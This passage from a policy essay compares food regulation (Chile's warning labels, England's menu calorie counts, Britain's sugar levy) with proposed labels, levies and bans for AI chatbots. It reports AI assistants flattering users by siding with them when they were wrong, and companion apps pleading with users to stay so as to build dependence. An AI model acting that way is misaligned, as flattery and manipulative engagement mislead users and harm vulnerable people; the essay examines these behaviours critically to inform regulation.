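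These estimates lack an untreated comparison group because the law covered the whole country. They also depend on how far back the trend begins. When Taillie and colleagues used only the last 18 months before the law, the fall in calories from food was no longer statistically significant, while the fall from drinks was smaller but still clear. Household totals also can't separate the effect of the octagonal labels from that of the marketing and school rules that took effect with them. Protests in late 2019 and then the pandemic disrupted the food supply, so the researchers could not evaluate the law's third phase.

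### Surprise matters more than the warning

Comparing individual products gets closer to the effect of the label. In *Equilibrium Effects of Food Labeling Policies*, Barahona, Otero and Otero (2023) studied breakfast cereal purchases by 524,000 regular customers of Walmart, Chile's largest food retailer. After the law, sales of labelled cereals fell by about 26% relative to unlabelled ones. A customer who switches from a labelled cereal to an unlabelled one lowers the first figure and raises the second, so labelled cereals did not necessarily lose a quarter of their sales.

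The researchers also wanted to know what shoppers had believed before the labels appeared. It was too late to ask Chileans, so they surveyed 1,500 people in Argentina, which had a similar food market and no labels yet. They then split the labelled cereals into those that respondents thought were relatively low in calories and those they thought were high. Demand for the first group fell by around 40% and stayed down until the data ended in March 2018. Demand for the second group dipped at first, but the effect faded within six months.

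The marketing restrictions applied to both groups, so they don't easily explain the difference. Shoppers seem to have reacted mainly to information that was new to them. Someone who buys granola for their health may learn from an octagonal warning label that it is less healthy than they thought, while someone who buys chocolate cereal as a treat learns little.

*Food Labeling Policies* (Barahona, Otero and colleagues, 2025), which shares three authors with the earlier study, extended the analysis to the rest of the supermarket. It found that sales of labelled soft drinks fell only about 10% relative to unlabelled ones, and that labels made no noticeable difference to sales of burgers or sweets. People's beliefs may again explain why the effects were small. The correlation between how much sugar people thought each soft drink contained and its actual sugar content was 0.94, where 1 would be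 a perfect match, compared with only 0.23 for calories in cereal.

Other differences between cereal and soft drinks may contribute. Soft drinks come in two sharply different kinds, diet and regular, whereas a cereal eater can switch to a cereal that is only slightly less sweet. People may also accept sugar in a soft drink that they would object to at breakfast. But the label didn't affect all labelled products about equally, as it should have if it worked simply by catching the eye.

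The later paper also found that shoppers hardly moved between categories, which matters for chatbots. They switched to a different cereal rather than to eggs or fruit, and cereal's share of breakfast spending stayed at 9.9%. Walmart customers bought 9% less sugar and 6% fewer calories per dollar in the first two years. The drop in sugar is about half the 17.6% that Taillie and colleagues estimated for the same phase, though they measured sugar per person and compared it with a projected trend. The studies agree on the direction of the effect, but its size remains uncertain.

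### How a label works, step by step

The 2023 paper includes an economic model that connects shoppers' beliefs about a cereal to the company's recipe. In the model, a cereal's value to a shopper is its taste minus its price and the harm it will do to their health. Shoppers know the taste and price but have to guess the sugar and calories, so they choose based on a belief that may be wrong.

The label is a signal with only two values, above the limit or below it. Suppose the calorie limit is 350 per 100 grams, and a shopper thinks that a granola has about 320, give or take 40. An octagon rules out every value up to 350, and if the shopper's uncertainty follows a bell curve, their best guess rises to about 373. Now take a chocolate cereal that the shopper already puts at 400, with the same uncertainty. The octagon rules out only a few unlikely values, and the best guess rises to about 408.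 The same symbol has shifted one belief by 53 calories and the other by 8. (These numbers are invented, but the calculation follows the model.)

Shoppers then compare the products again, and some switch from the granola to an unlabelled cereal. How many switch depends on how much they care about calories and whether they can find an alternative they like nearly as much. Shoppers also learn from a missing octagon, because a cereal they suspected of being unhealthy looks better without one.

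Companies may change their recipes when shoppers switch away from labeled cereals. A cereal with 360 calories, just over the limit, loses many customers because of the label, so its maker has good reason to reformulate. A cereal with 450 calories would need a much larger change, and its maker may decide to keep the label. In the model, companies that reformulated to avoid a label faced extra production costs averaging 4.4% of the price of cereal, and shoppers bore some of that.

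Barahona and colleagues used the model to estimate how much the labels were worth to consumers, counting health, price and taste together. If companies had done nothing, the labels would have been worth $0.27 per person per year. Letting companies change prices reduced that to $0.25, because unlabelled cereals became more popular and their makers could charge more. Letting them change recipes as well raised it to $0.46, 70% more than if companies had done nothing. These sums are small because the average customer spent only about $25 a year on cereal.

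The model assumes that a reformulated cereal tastes the same as before and that the sweeteners that often replaced the sugar do no harm. It also assumes that shoppers' only problem is missing information, which leaves out people who know what they are eating and can't stop. Even under these assumptions, the octagons gave consumers only 8% of what they would have gained from knowing the exact contents of every box, because a label that is either present or absent leaves out most of the information.

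Reformulation varied widely between products. Reyes, Taillie and colleagues (2020), in *Changes in the amount of nutrient of packaged foods and beverages*, compared best-selling products before the law with those on sale in early 2017. The share over at least one first-phase limit fell from 51% to 44%, mostly through small changes near the limits. Among milk-based drinks it fell from 32% to 2%, but every savoury snack in the 2017 sample was over at least one limit. Biscuits hardly changed either. In the later Walmart data, manufacturers had reformulated fewer than 10% of the biscuits over the sugar limit to get below it. Sugar gives biscuits their bulk, and those made with a cheap sweetener instead may crumble.

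### Calorie counts on menus

Calorie counts are more precise than octagonal warning labels but seem to have less effect. *Can calorie (energy) labelling change people's selection and consumption of food*, a 2025 review by Cochrane, an organization that assesses health research, combined 16 randomized studies of what people select. On a 600-calorie meal, labels led people to choose 11 fewer calories, or 1.8%, and the reviewers have high confidence in this result. People may also eat 35 fewer calories, but this estimate comes from smaller and weaker studies.

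In April 2022, England began requiring restaurants, cafés, pubs and takeaways with at least 250 employees to show calories on their menus and state that adults need around 2,000 a day. In *Evaluating the association between the introduction of mandatory calorie labelling*, Polden, Jones and colleagues (2024) interviewed 6,578 customers leaving the same kinds of outlets before and after the rule took effect. The calories they bought per visit did not change significantly. The adjusted estimate was a rise of 11, with a margin of error from a fall of 27 to a rise of 50.

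The interviews suggest that most customers either didn't notice the calorie information or didn't use it. The share who noticed it rose from 16.5% to 31.8% after the rule, but only 22% of those who then noticed it said they had used it, or roughly one customer in fifteen. Customers had underestimated the calories in their meals by about 250 on average. The labels reduced that error but didn't change what people ordered, perhaps because some cared more about the meal than about its calories.

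*Changes in out-of-home food purchasing following the introduction of England's calorie labelling* (Kalbus, Adams and colleagues, 2026) used purchase records from a panel of about 7,500 people, with independent outlets in Scotland and Wales for comparison. It found no evidence of a change either. People in England were buying about 2,350 calories a week away from home, and the margin of error for the change ran from a fall of 471 calories to a rise of 280. An effect the size Cochrane reports would be about 42 calories a week, far too small for this study to detect. The English evidence therefore makes a large effect unlikely but doesn't rule out a small one.

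Not all businesses complied, which would have weakened any effect. Kalbus and colleagues cite a survey in which a fifth of the outlets showed no calorie information and only 15% met every part of the guidance. The rule also did little to change recipes. In *Changes in energy content of menu items at out-of-home food outlets*, Essman, Burgoine and colleagues (2025) compared the online menus of 78 chains and found that the average item had 9 fewer calories after the rule, a fall of 2%. This was because the chains dropped some higher-calorie dishes and added lower-calorie ones, while dishes that stayed on the menu had as many calories as before.

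Calorie labeling doesn't set a threshold for restaurants to get under. If a restaurant cuts a burger from 810 calories to 790, the menu shows a slightly smaller number that few people will notice. In Chile, the same percentage cut could remove a black octagon from the front of the box by bringing a food below the threshold. But Chile also restricted marketing and school sales, and people may care less about calories when they eat out, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference comes from the design of the label.

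### Telling people that a chatbot is not human

The twelve state laws differ on when users must be told they are talking to an AI. According to Tobey and colleagues, some require this notice only at the start of an interaction, others also require it during long conversations, and several are stricter when the user is a minor. Washington's law goes furthest against deception because it requires companies to prevent a chatbot from claiming to be human to any user, whereas several other states require this only for minors.

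A notice that a companion is software tells most adult users of the app little they don't already know, like a warning octagon on a chocolate bar. Suppose a user is already 99% sure that the companion is software. Even if they believe the notice completely, it can raise their confidence by at most one percentage point. Suppose, too, that this user would spend an hour less each day on the app if they went from thinking the companion was human to knowing it was software. If the response is proportional to the change in belief, the notice would reduce their use by at most 36 seconds a day.

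Disclosing a measured rate of excess agreement could change users' beliefs much more. In tests by Cheng and colleagues, leading models sided with the writer in 51% of disputes where most people had blamed the writer. A user who had guessed 20% would have to raise that estimate by 31 percentage points, though the English menus show that they might not act differently as a result.

Telling users that they are talking to an AI is useful when they are unsure or mistaken about it. Someone chatting with a bank's support desk may not know whether a person is typing, and someone on a dating site may be certain that a chatbot is human. Young children may also be less sure than adults, so a notice could still change what they believe. These cases justify a notice at the start and a ban on false claims to be human. They don't show that a notice will reduce emotional dependence among people who already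 knew their companion was an AI when they chose it.

People in the trial by Kirk and colleagues knew they were talking to an AI and still grew attached to the warm versions. A user can accept that a companion is a machine and still believe it cares about them, and the disclosure "you are talking to an AI" does not contradict that belief.

A repeated reminder might also work by interrupting the conversation. Someone who sees a message after three hours may look at the clock and go to bed, even if they have learned nothing about the chatbot. If so, the length of the pause and the ease of dismissing the message probably matter more than what it says about AI. Judging by the food evidence, the effect probably would not last, since shoppers went back within six months to the cereals they had always known were high in calories. However, a message that stops the conversation is harder to ignore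 than a label on a cereal box.

Reminders could also do harm. Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo warn that an isolated person who turns to a chatbot for comfort may feel more alone when it keeps pointing out that nobody is there. Their warning rests on argument rather than a trial, but it is plausible because people who talk longest are the most likely to see repeated reminders, and some of them have few other people to talk to. A reminder might also prompt some of them to call a friend.

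Calorie labels have raised a similar worry. Kalbus and colleagues cite interviews with people in England who have had eating disorders, and these suggest that calorie counts on menus can make an illness worse or recovery harder. Some unavoidable harm of this kind might be justified if a rule does a lot of good on average, but the rule is much harder to defend if its average benefit is small or zero.

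Settling the matter for chatbots would take a trial. Researchers could randomly assign users of companion chatbots to a single notice at sign-up or to repeated reminders, then track how long they talk, how lonely they feel and how often they see other people. They would also need to record distress just after a reminder, because a monthly average could hide it. Until someone publishes such results, a clear notice at sign-up is easy to justify, but we can only hope that repeated reminders help adults who already know what they are using.

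### What a useful label could say

A better label would describe how the assistant behaves. For sycophancy, it could read: "In 100 test disputes where most people blamed the user, this assistant took the user's side in 51." Users could understand this without a definition of flattery. The figure would be more useful beside a rival product's, because Chilean shoppers used labels to choose between cereals rather than to decide whether to eat cereal. Similarly, a label on a companion app might lead users to switch to a franker app, but legislators shouldn't expect it to get them to spend time with friends instead.

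Emotional dependence is harder to put on a label than sugar content, because it takes weeks to develop and varies from person to person. A label could instead report product behaviours that may encourage dependence. Testers could count how many unprompted messages an app sends in a week, or say goodbye 100 times and count how often the chatbot pleads with them to stay. They could finish such tests in days. But researchers would still have to show that these behaviours lead to dependence, just as nutritionists had to link sugar to disease before octagonal warning labels made sense.

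Before designing any label, a regulator could copy the Argentine survey by asking users to guess how often each of several assistants sides with someone who is in the wrong, then comparing the guesses with test results. A label might be worth having if the guesses were as poor as those for calories in cereal, but would be a waste of effort if they were as accurate as those for sugar in soft drinks. The survey would cost far less than a national labelling scheme, and the regulator could also use it to ask whether people mind assistants behaving this way.

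Customers may not mind a label saying that an assistant flatters them. Participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues preferred the flattering model, and some customers might read "takes your side in 51 disputes out of 100" as a recommendation. Plenty of people look for a supportive listener, whereas shoppers don't usually look for extra sodium. The label would therefore have to make the problem clear, for example with the wording "wrongly told the user they were right", and a regulator should test it on users first. In the United States, a company that disputes the wording could challenge it in court as compelled speech.

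A warning label may be more useful to people who choose an assistant for someone else. A parent or school doesn't get the pleasure of being flattered and has good reason to want a frank assistant. Chile used its nutrient limits this way when it barred schools from selling any product that carried an octagonal warning label. A measured standard for assistants could also help schools decide what to buy, even if most adult users never looked at it.

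A label also has to appear when people are making a choice. Shoppers see an octagonal warning as they reach for the box, but someone who has used the same assistant for a year isn't comparing products. The app store and the sign-up page are obvious places for a behaviour label, but only new users would see it there. Existing users could see it when they ask for a judgement, such as who was right in a quarrel. This would be more intrusive, and a company would need a reliable way to recognize such requests.

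Finally, a label has to distinguish between products. In the Walmart data, 59% of spending was in categories where virtually all products or virtually none were labelled, so the labels did little to help shoppers choose between them. All 11 models tested by Cheng and colleagues endorsed users more than people did. A warning for any assistant that agrees more than a human would might therefore appear on every leading product, and users would soon stop noticing it. Publishing each assistant's rate of agreement avoids this problem, but it loses the cutoff that gave Chilean companies a reason to change their recipes. A regulator could combine the two by requiring a warning above a set rate, with the exact figure underneath.

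### Whether companies would change the assistant

A notice that an AI companion is not human gives developers no reason to improve their product, because the most manipulative companion must carry the same notice as the most careful one. It therefore lacks a benefit of food warning labels, which can help even people who never read them by leading companies to change their recipes. In the cereal model, recipe changes nearly doubled the benefit to consumers.

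A warning tied to a measured behaviour would give developers a reason to change that behaviour if the warning drove customers away. Nobody knows how many customers would leave. The cereal makers most exposed to Chile's law were those whose products people wrongly thought were healthy, and in the model some companies lost more than 20% of their profits while others gained around 10%. By analogy, a sycophancy warning should worry the maker of an assistant known for sound advice more than the maker of an app marketed as an adoring partner.

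How hard it is to change the product matters as much. Making an assistant less likely to tell users they were right when they were wrong may be like taking sugar out of juice. The developer can keep the friendly tone, and many users may not notice. OpenAI replaced its sycophantic model in about a day, so the technical work can be quick. Making a companion less likely to inspire attachment may be more like taking sugar out of a biscuit, because the product depends on that affection. Users protested when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in favour of GPT-5, which they found colder, and the company brought GPT-4o back for paying users. The developer of a companion may prefer to keep the product as it is and accept the label.

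## Levies that reward a changed product

A warning label costs a company money only if it drives customers away, while a levy costs money on every unit sold. A levy would therefore give the maker of a companion app a reason to change it even if users didn't mind a warning. Governments have tried such levies most thoroughly on soft drinks. Britain's is the most useful example for people designing AI rules, because its designers wanted companies to avoid paying it by changing their drinks.

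### Raising the price or changing the recipe

Some drinks taxes charge the same amount per litre however sweet the drink is. Leibinger, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of tiered soft drink taxes in Europe*, call this a flat tax. Shops raise the price and some customers buy less, but a cola maker that takes out half the sugar still owes the same tax, so the tax gives it no reason to do so. Under a tiered tax, the rate rises with the sugar content, and a company can cut its bill by changing the recipe. People who keep buying the same drink then get less sugar without having to pay more.

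A tiered tax can still raise prices, since some companies will keep their recipe and pay the tax. Whether the tax works mainly through higher prices or new recipes matters because buyers pay the higher prices, while companies bear most of the burden of changing a recipe.

### How the British levy works

George Osborne, then Chancellor of the Exchequer, announced the Soft Drinks Industry Levy in March 2016, and it took effect in April 2018. Manufacturers and importers pay it. The original rates were 24p a litre for drinks with at least 8 grams of sugar per 100 ml and 18p for those with at least 5 but less than 8. Drinks with less than 5 grams were not taxed. Pure fruit juice, drinks that were at least three-quarters milk, and companies selling under a million litres a year were exempt. Scarborough, Adhikari and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of the announcement and implementation of the UK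 Soft Drinks Industry*, explain that the two-year gap gave manufacturers time to change recipes, shrink bottles or replace products before the levy took effect.

The tiers make some recipe changes very profitable and others worthless:

| Change in sugar per 100 ml | Sugar removed per litre | Levy saved per litre |
|---|---|---|
| 10 g to 4.9 g | 51 g | 24p |
| 10 g to 7.9 g | 21 g | 6p |
| 10 g to 8.1 g | 19 g | nothing |
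| 5 g to 4.9 g | 1 g | 18p |
| 4.9 g to zero | 49 g | nothing |

A company will reformulate if the levy it saves is more than the cost of new ingredients and of sales lost to customers who dislike the new taste. The decision is easy for the maker of a drink with exactly 5 grams of sugar per 100ml, since removing one gram per litre saves 18p a litre. The maker of a 10-gram drink has to get below 5 grams to escape the levy entirely, and saves nothing by stopping at 8.1. Luick, Bandy and colleagues (2024) record in *The impact of the UK soft drink industry levy* that the two-litre bottle of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink, fell from 10.3 grams to 4.7, which saves its maker 48p a bottle.

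### What companies did

Most manufacturers changed their recipes. Scarborough and colleagues collected product data from the websites of three large supermarkets between September 2015 and February 2019. Before the levy was announced, about half of the drinks within its scope had more than 5 grams of sugar per 100 ml. By February 2019, that share was 33.8 percentage points lower than expected from the earlier trend. The share barely changed among exempt juices and milk drinks, so a general turn against sugar is unlikely to explain the drop. Dickson, Gehrsitz and Kemp (2023), in *Does a Spoonful of Sugar Levy Help the Calories Go Down*, found that all brands except a few global ones cut their sugar enough to avoid the levy.

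Much of this happened before the levy was due. Rogers, Pell and colleagues (2020), in *Anticipatory changes in British household purchases of soft drinks*, found that by March 2018 households were buying 38% less from the lower tier than the earlier trend predicted, and getting 69% more sugar from untaxed drinks. Manufacturers were removing just enough sugar to move their drinks from the lower tier into the untaxed group.

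Researchers disagree about how much the levy raised prices. Scarborough and colleagues found that prices for drinks in the top tier rose by 7.5p a litre, or 31% of the 24p levy, while prices in the lower tier fell slightly. Dickson and colleagues found that brands which kept their sugar raised prices by more than the levy. Luick and colleagues found that top-tier prices at Tesco, the largest supermarket chain, rose by about twice the levy. The samples may explain part of the gap, because Scarborough and colleagues left out drinks costing over £1 a litre, which excluded many small cans and energy drinks. One author of the Dickson paper, Jonathan Kemp, worked at AG Barr, which makes Irn-Bru, but the Tesco study found a similar pattern. The 31% estimate is the best known, but it is probably not a good basis for forecasts.

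### Why household sugar fell by only 2.7%

*Changes in soft drinks purchased by British households* (Rogers, Pell and colleagues, 2023) is the main household study. It corrects an earlier paper that the team retracted over a weighting error. The study tracked purchases by about 22,000 households until March 2019, a year after the levy began. Sugar from top-tier drinks was 42.6% below the projected trend, and sugar from lower-tier drinks was 87.8% below. Yet sugar from all soft drinks was down by only 8.0 grams per household per week, or 2.7%.

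The first two figures are large mainly because some drinks moved out of the taxed tiers, so their remaining sugar was counted in the untaxed group. Suppose a household buys a litre a week of a drink with 55 grams of sugar per litre, and the maker cuts it to 49. The lower tier loses 55 grams and the untaxed group gains 49, but the household's sugar falls by only 6. In the data, the top tier lost 16.2 grams a week and the lower tier 11.5, while the untaxed group gained 19.2, for a net fall of 8.5 grams. Small and uncertain changes in milk, juice and powdered drinks bring the fall to about 8.

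Two features of the calculation also lower the percentage. "All soft drinks" includes milk, which supplied more than half of the sugar in the total and which the levy was not meant to cover. Sugar from the sweetest drinks had also been falling steeply before the announcement, so the researchers credited the levy only with the fall beyond that trend. In *Reductions in sugar sales from soft drinks in the UK*, Bandy, Scarborough and colleagues (2020) report that sugar sold in soft drinks fell by 30% per person between 2015 and 2018, but they say this before-and-after figure doesn't isolate the levy's effect. The UK government was less careful in *Strengthening the Soft Drinks Industry Levy* (2025), which credits the levy with removing almost half the sugar from shop-bought soft drinks.

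The true effect probably lies between 2.7% and the ministers' figure of one half. Some of the decline before 2016 may have come from companies that expected a tax, in which case subtracting the earlier trend removes part of the policy's effect.

### Intake, income and obesity

Household shopping records miss drinks that people buy and finish away from home. *Estimated changes in free sugar consumption* (Rogers, Cummins and colleagues, 2024) used food diaries from a national survey, which cover eating and drinking anywhere. A year after the levy began, children were getting 3.0 grams a day less sugar from drinks than the earlier trend predicted, and adults 5.2 grams less. The reduction in the household study works out at only about half a gram per person per day.

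Drinking away from home explains some of that difference, but the diaries also can't isolate the levy's effect. Adults' sugar from their whole diet fell by 10.9 grams a day, so more than half of the drop came from food, which the levy didn't cover. Something else was evidently reducing sugar at the same time, perhaps publicity or the government's voluntary sugar programme, and it may have affected drinks as well. The survey is also small, with about 40 adults and 40 children in a typical month. Still, Dickson and colleagues found a similar reduction using sales data, just under 6,500 calories per person per year, or roughly 4.5 grams of sugar a day. They attribute more than 80% of it to new recipes. A few grams a day seems a fair estimate of the levy's effect.

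Poorer households did well under the British drinks levy, although drinks taxes have a reputation for hurting the poor, who buy more sugary drinks. *Changes in household purchasing of soft drinks* (Rogers, Cummins and colleagues, 2025) reports that by November 2019, households with incomes under £20,000 were buying 14.0% less sugar from drinks than the trend predicted, while those with incomes above £50,000 were buying 3.4% more. Households with children were buying 13.7% less, and those without children 5.0% more. When the recipe changes, the people who drink the most benefit the most, without paying extra.

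The evidence on obesity is more mixed. *Associations between trajectories of obesity prevalence in English primary school children* (Rogers, Cummins and colleagues, 2023) used measurements from a national programme that weighs about a million pupils a year. Obesity among girls aged 10 and 11 was 1.6 percentage points below the projected trend, a relative fall of 8.0%, and the drop was larger in deprived areas. Boys of that age and children aged 4 and 5 showed no overall change. This is a strange pattern for a sugar levy, since boys drink more soft drinks than girls do. The result for girls is encouraging, but it would be more convincing with an explanation for the lack of change among boys.

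Other European countries with tiered soft drink taxes haven't matched Britain's success. Leibinger and colleagues compared four countries that had these taxes with a weighted mix of countries that had none. By the eighth year, the average British soft drink had 1.7 grams less sugar per 100 ml than the comparison predicted. The estimated falls in France and Portugal were 0.6 and 0.3 grams, and the estimate for Ireland was a rise of 0.4, but chance could account for all three. The French and Portuguese taxes had lower rates than the British one, which may be why companies there cut less sugar. *Ireland's sugar tax on soft drinks worked* (Walsh, 2026) reports on researchers who are more positive about the Irish tax but also think that higher rates would give makers a stronger incentive to cut sugar.

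### The changes planned for 2028

In November 2025 the government announced that the lower threshold will drop from 5 grams to 4.5 on 1 January 2028. The exemptions for sweetened milk drinks and plant-based substitutes will end on the same day, with an allowance for the sugar that milk naturally contains. Ministers had first proposed 4 grams and April 2027, but they raised the threshold and delayed the start after manufacturers complained that the government was "moving the goalposts". HMRC published the draft legislation in July 2026 (*Changes to the Soft Drinks Industry Levy*, 2026). Germany also plans to start a sugar tax on 1 January 2028, according to FoodBev Media's *Germany approves sugar tax on drinks from 2028*. Henry's *Germany approves draft sugar tax on soft drinks* (2026) describes its rates as tiered by sugar content.

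The British reform will probably achieve little. IFS's *Soft Drinks Bottling Line*, a 2026 report from the Institute for Fiscal Studies, a London research institute, predicts that it will cut intake by 0.3 calories per person per day, compared with about 18 for the original levy. About 8% of soft drinks by volume sit just under the present threshold, up from 2% before the levy. Their makers need to remove only another half a gram of sugar per 100 ml to keep avoiding the levy, whose rates had risen to 19.4p and 25.9p by 2026.

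The IFS also found that a small recipe change can reduce sugar consumption less than leaving the recipe alone. If the maker of a drink with 49 grams of sugar a litre cuts it to 44, every litre sold contains 5 grams less. If the maker leaves the recipe alone, the levy raises the price and some buyers switch to a diet version, which saves 49 grams for every litre they replace. If buyers would have replaced more than about one litre in ten, the recipe change saves less sugar than the price rise would have. The reform also leaves the top rate unchanged, so the sweetest drinks become cheaper relative to the newly taxed ones. A legislator who counts reformulated products as successes could miss both effects.

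Revenue is another poor measure of success. The levy raised £240 million in its first year against a forecast of £520 million, because manufacturers had changed so many drinks to avoid it. The government had said it would spend the money on school sport and breakfast clubs, but a levy like this is a bad way to fund anything permanent, since its revenue falls as more products change.

### Mexico and the American cities

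Mexico's tax works mainly through the price. It began in January 2014 at one peso a litre, about a tenth of the price of a typical sugary drink. Arantxa Colchero and colleagues estimated in 2017 that purchases of taxed drinks were 5.5% below trend in the first year and 9.7% below in the second. In their 2025 income study, Rogers and colleagues cite signs that the fall levelled off in the third year, though Luick and colleagues point to evidence that the fall lasted until 2018. Poorer households responded more than richer ones, as in Britain, but in Mexico they did so by going without or buying something else.

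Several American cities charge more, typically one to two cents an ounce, or roughly 35 to 70 cents a litre. Rogers and colleagues cite an evaluation of five large cities which found that people were buying 33% less of the taxed drinks after two years. A 2024 five-city comparison by Scott Kaplan and colleagues found that prices had risen by about a third. Shoppers can avoid city taxes by driving to the suburbs, and cross-border shopping was also a problem for Denmark's short-lived tax on saturated fat.

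The American 33% counts only taxed drinks, while the British 2.7% counts sugar from every soft drink, including milk, so comparing them doesn't show that price works better. The closest British equivalent to the American figure is the 37.8% fall in the volume of top-tier drinks, though some of that fall came from drinks changing tier. A more useful difference is that a price-led tax works even on a product that nobody knows how to improve, as long as people pay for it, while a recipe-led tax needs a cheap substitute for the harmful ingredient. Soft drink makers already had sweeteners.

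### How large should a levy be?

Hunt Allcott, a co-author of the *Digital Addiction* study, worked out an answer with Benjamin Lockwood and Dmitry Taubinsky in *Regressive Sin Taxes, with an Application to the Optimal Soda Tax* (2019). For a government that can also adjust income tax, the best tax per litre is

t = γ̄(1 + σ) + e − Cov(g, s) / R

The first part corrects drinkers' mistakes. γ̄ is the internality per litre, in money, averaged over the litres that drinkers would give up because of a tax. σ is positive if more of the benefit of this correction goes to poorer people. e is the cost per litre to everyone else, such as public spending on health care.

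The last part accounts for the tax's burden on the poor. In it, g is how much society values an extra pound for a given person, which averages 1 and is higher for people with less money. How much that person drinks is s, counting only differences due to taste, not income. The covariance of g and s is positive when poorer people drink more. R is how much average consumption falls for each penny of tax.

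In an example with invented numbers, the poorer half of the population has g = 1.2 and drinks 3 litres a week, while the other half has g = 0.8 and drinks 1 litre. Everyone neglects 20p of harm per litre, and each litre costs other people 8p. A penny of tax reduces average consumption by 0.02 litres, and each group cuts back in proportion to what it drinks.

- Poorer people account for three-quarters of the reduction, which makes σ = (1.2 × 1.5 + 0.8 × 0.5) / 2 − 1 = 0.1. The correction for mistakes is 20 × 1.1 = 22p.
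- The covariance is (1.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1) / 2 − 2 = 0.2. Dividing by 0.02 gives a deduction of 10p.
- The tax is therefore 22 + 8 − 10 = 20p a litre.

If people were only half as responsive, the deduction would double to 20p and the tax would fall to 10p, because a tax that hardly changes what people drink mostly costs them money.

The three economists estimated that the best national tax on sugary drinks in the United States would be between 1 and 2.1 cents an ounce. The hard part was measuring how far buyers, on average, underestimate or ignore the harm to themselves. To do this, the economists surveyed people on nutrition and self-control and compared the answers with what they bought. The IFS cites their estimate that the average household would drink 38% to 48% less if it had a dietician's knowledge and perfect self-control. It also points out that the tax leaves anyone who already weighs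 the harm correctly and simply likes cola worse off.

The formula assumes the recipe is fixed, which is a serious omission for a levy that worked mostly by getting companies to change their recipes. But the first part of the formula still applies. If a company is charged for a harmful feature an amount equal to the harm its customers fail to take into account plus the harm to others, it will remove the feature whenever that costs less than paying.

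### What to charge an assistant's maker for

A drinks levy charges for each litre at a rate based on sugar content, and both volume and sugar are easy to measure. For an AI assistant, a legislator could base the levy on minutes of use, number of messages, advertising revenue, or how often the assistant shows some dependence-building behaviour in tests.

A levy on minutes of use or messages would be easy to calculate, since every company logs both. Messages are the worse choice, because a developer could halve the count by making each reply twice as long. Advertising revenue is even easier to measure, since companies already report it to the tax office, and taxing it would weaken the incentive to hold people's attention. But that tax would miss companion apps funded by subscriptions, and flattery that a model learns from thumbs-up ratings, which can happen without advertising.

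The closest existing proposals are about advertising. In 2019 the economist Paul Romer suggested a progressive tax on revenue from targeted digital adverts, to push platforms towards subscriptions. Maryland has taxed digital advertising since 2022 at between 2.5% and 10%, but the rate depends on a company's worldwide revenue, not on how its product affects people. In 2025 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, floated a "token tax" that would take a small share of the revenue from each use of a model to spread the gains from automation, so it would tax useful work by design. No government appears to have charged a developer for making an assistant hard to give up, and the twelve state companion laws impose legal obligations instead.

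A hypothetical levy on either time or behaviour could use the British rates, charging 18p or 24p per user per month. Under the time levy, the lower rate would start at an average of 30 minutes a day and the higher at 60. Under the behaviour levy, testers would say goodbye to the assistant 100 times and count how often it pleads with them to stay. The lower rate would start at 5 pleas and the higher at 8.

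| Product | Minutes a day | Pleas per 100 goodbyes | Time levy | Behaviour levy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding assistant | 90 | 0 | 24p | nothing |
| Language tutor | 35 | 2 | 18p | nothing |
| Clingy companion | 25 | 30 | nothing | 24p |
| The same companion, retrained | 25 | 4 | nothing | nothing |

The time levy gets the first three cases wrong. It charges for the two useful products, most of all for the programmer's tool, but not for the clingy companion. A tutor that taught the same lesson in 25 minutes would save its maker 18p, which would reward a real improvement, but the maker could save just as much by cutting lessons short. Time is also a bad guide to attachment, because participants in the trial by Kirk and colleagues grew attached to warm models in conversations of five to ten minutes a day. It is also unclear how to count the time when an assistant spends three hours on a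 task while its user is away.

The behaviour levy charges the right product, and the maker can stop paying by changing how that product behaves. With ten million users, the companion's maker would owe £2.4 million a month until it retrained the model to stop pleading. The incentive is the same as in Britain's soft drinks levy, but the maker has less reason to fear losing customers, because few users would miss the pleading, while cola drinkers would miss the sugar.

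### The measurement has to bear the weight

The levy would then depend on a test, and because an assistant's replies vary, luck affects the result. Suppose a companion's true rate of pleading is 6% of goodbyes, so it should owe the lower rate of levy. In a test of 100 goodbyes, it would score under 5% about 28% of the time and owe nothing. With 2,000 goodbyes, the chance of that drops to about 3%. Machines can run the conversations, so a longer test is affordable, and setting a tax would justify the expense even if issuing a label might not.

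It is harder to know whether the test counts the right thing, because nobody has yet shown how much dependence a plea at the end of a conversation causes. A company could also replace the pleas with more morning messages. The British drinks that stopped at 4.9 grams of sugar suggest how precisely companies will fit their products to a levy's terms. A levy on several behaviours would be harder to dodge, but the government would have to decide how many morning messages do as much harm as one plea.

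Setting the rate requires an estimate of the harm that users don't weigh, and none exists. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, a warm model instead of a cold one led about 4 more users in 100 to want the assistant more while liking it less. If each of them bore £60 a year of harm that they hadn't weighed, the average across all users would be £2.40 a year, or 20p a month, close to the invented rates above. The £60 is also invented. Researchers could begin to estimate the real figure by asking what users would pay for an assistant that wasn't built to keep them engaged, or by offering them limits on their own future use, as *Digital Addiction* did with phones.

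Even a levy of a few pence would matter a great deal to a free service. In August 2026, OpenAI's advertising was bringing in about $1 billion a year from a service with more than a billion weekly users, or less than a dollar per user. A levy of 24p per user a month comes to £2.88 a year, several times as much. Faced with that bill, a developer would retrain its model quickly if it could. If it couldn't pass the test, or doubted that the results would be consistent, its cheapest response might be to drop the free tier, and people who can't afford a subscription would lose the assistant altogether. A legislator could reduce that risk by starting with a low rate and announcing increases in advance. Drinks makers needed two years to change their recipes. Developers can retrain a model much faster, so most of the notice period would be spent proving that the test works.

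## Bans and limits on ingredients and on chatbot behaviours

A company can pay a levy and leave its product unchanged. A ban forces the company to change the product, even for customers who liked the old one, so legislators need to be surer that people can do without the banned feature. Food regulators were sure enough to ban industrial trans fat, but they have been more cautious with salt because people notice when it is missing. Governments have now begun to ban particular chatbot behaviours, and some of these, like trans fat, are much easier to do without than others.

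### How regulators got rid of trans fat

Manufacturers make industrial trans fat when they bubble hydrogen through vegetable oil to make it partly solid. The oil is cheap, keeps for months and can be used for frying repeatedly. It also raises LDL cholesterol, which builds up in arteries, and lowers HDL cholesterol, which helps clear it. Dariush Mozaffarian and colleagues estimated in 2006 that people who get an extra 2% of their calories from trans fat, or about 4.4 grams a day on a 2,000-calorie diet, have a 23% higher rate of coronary heart disease.

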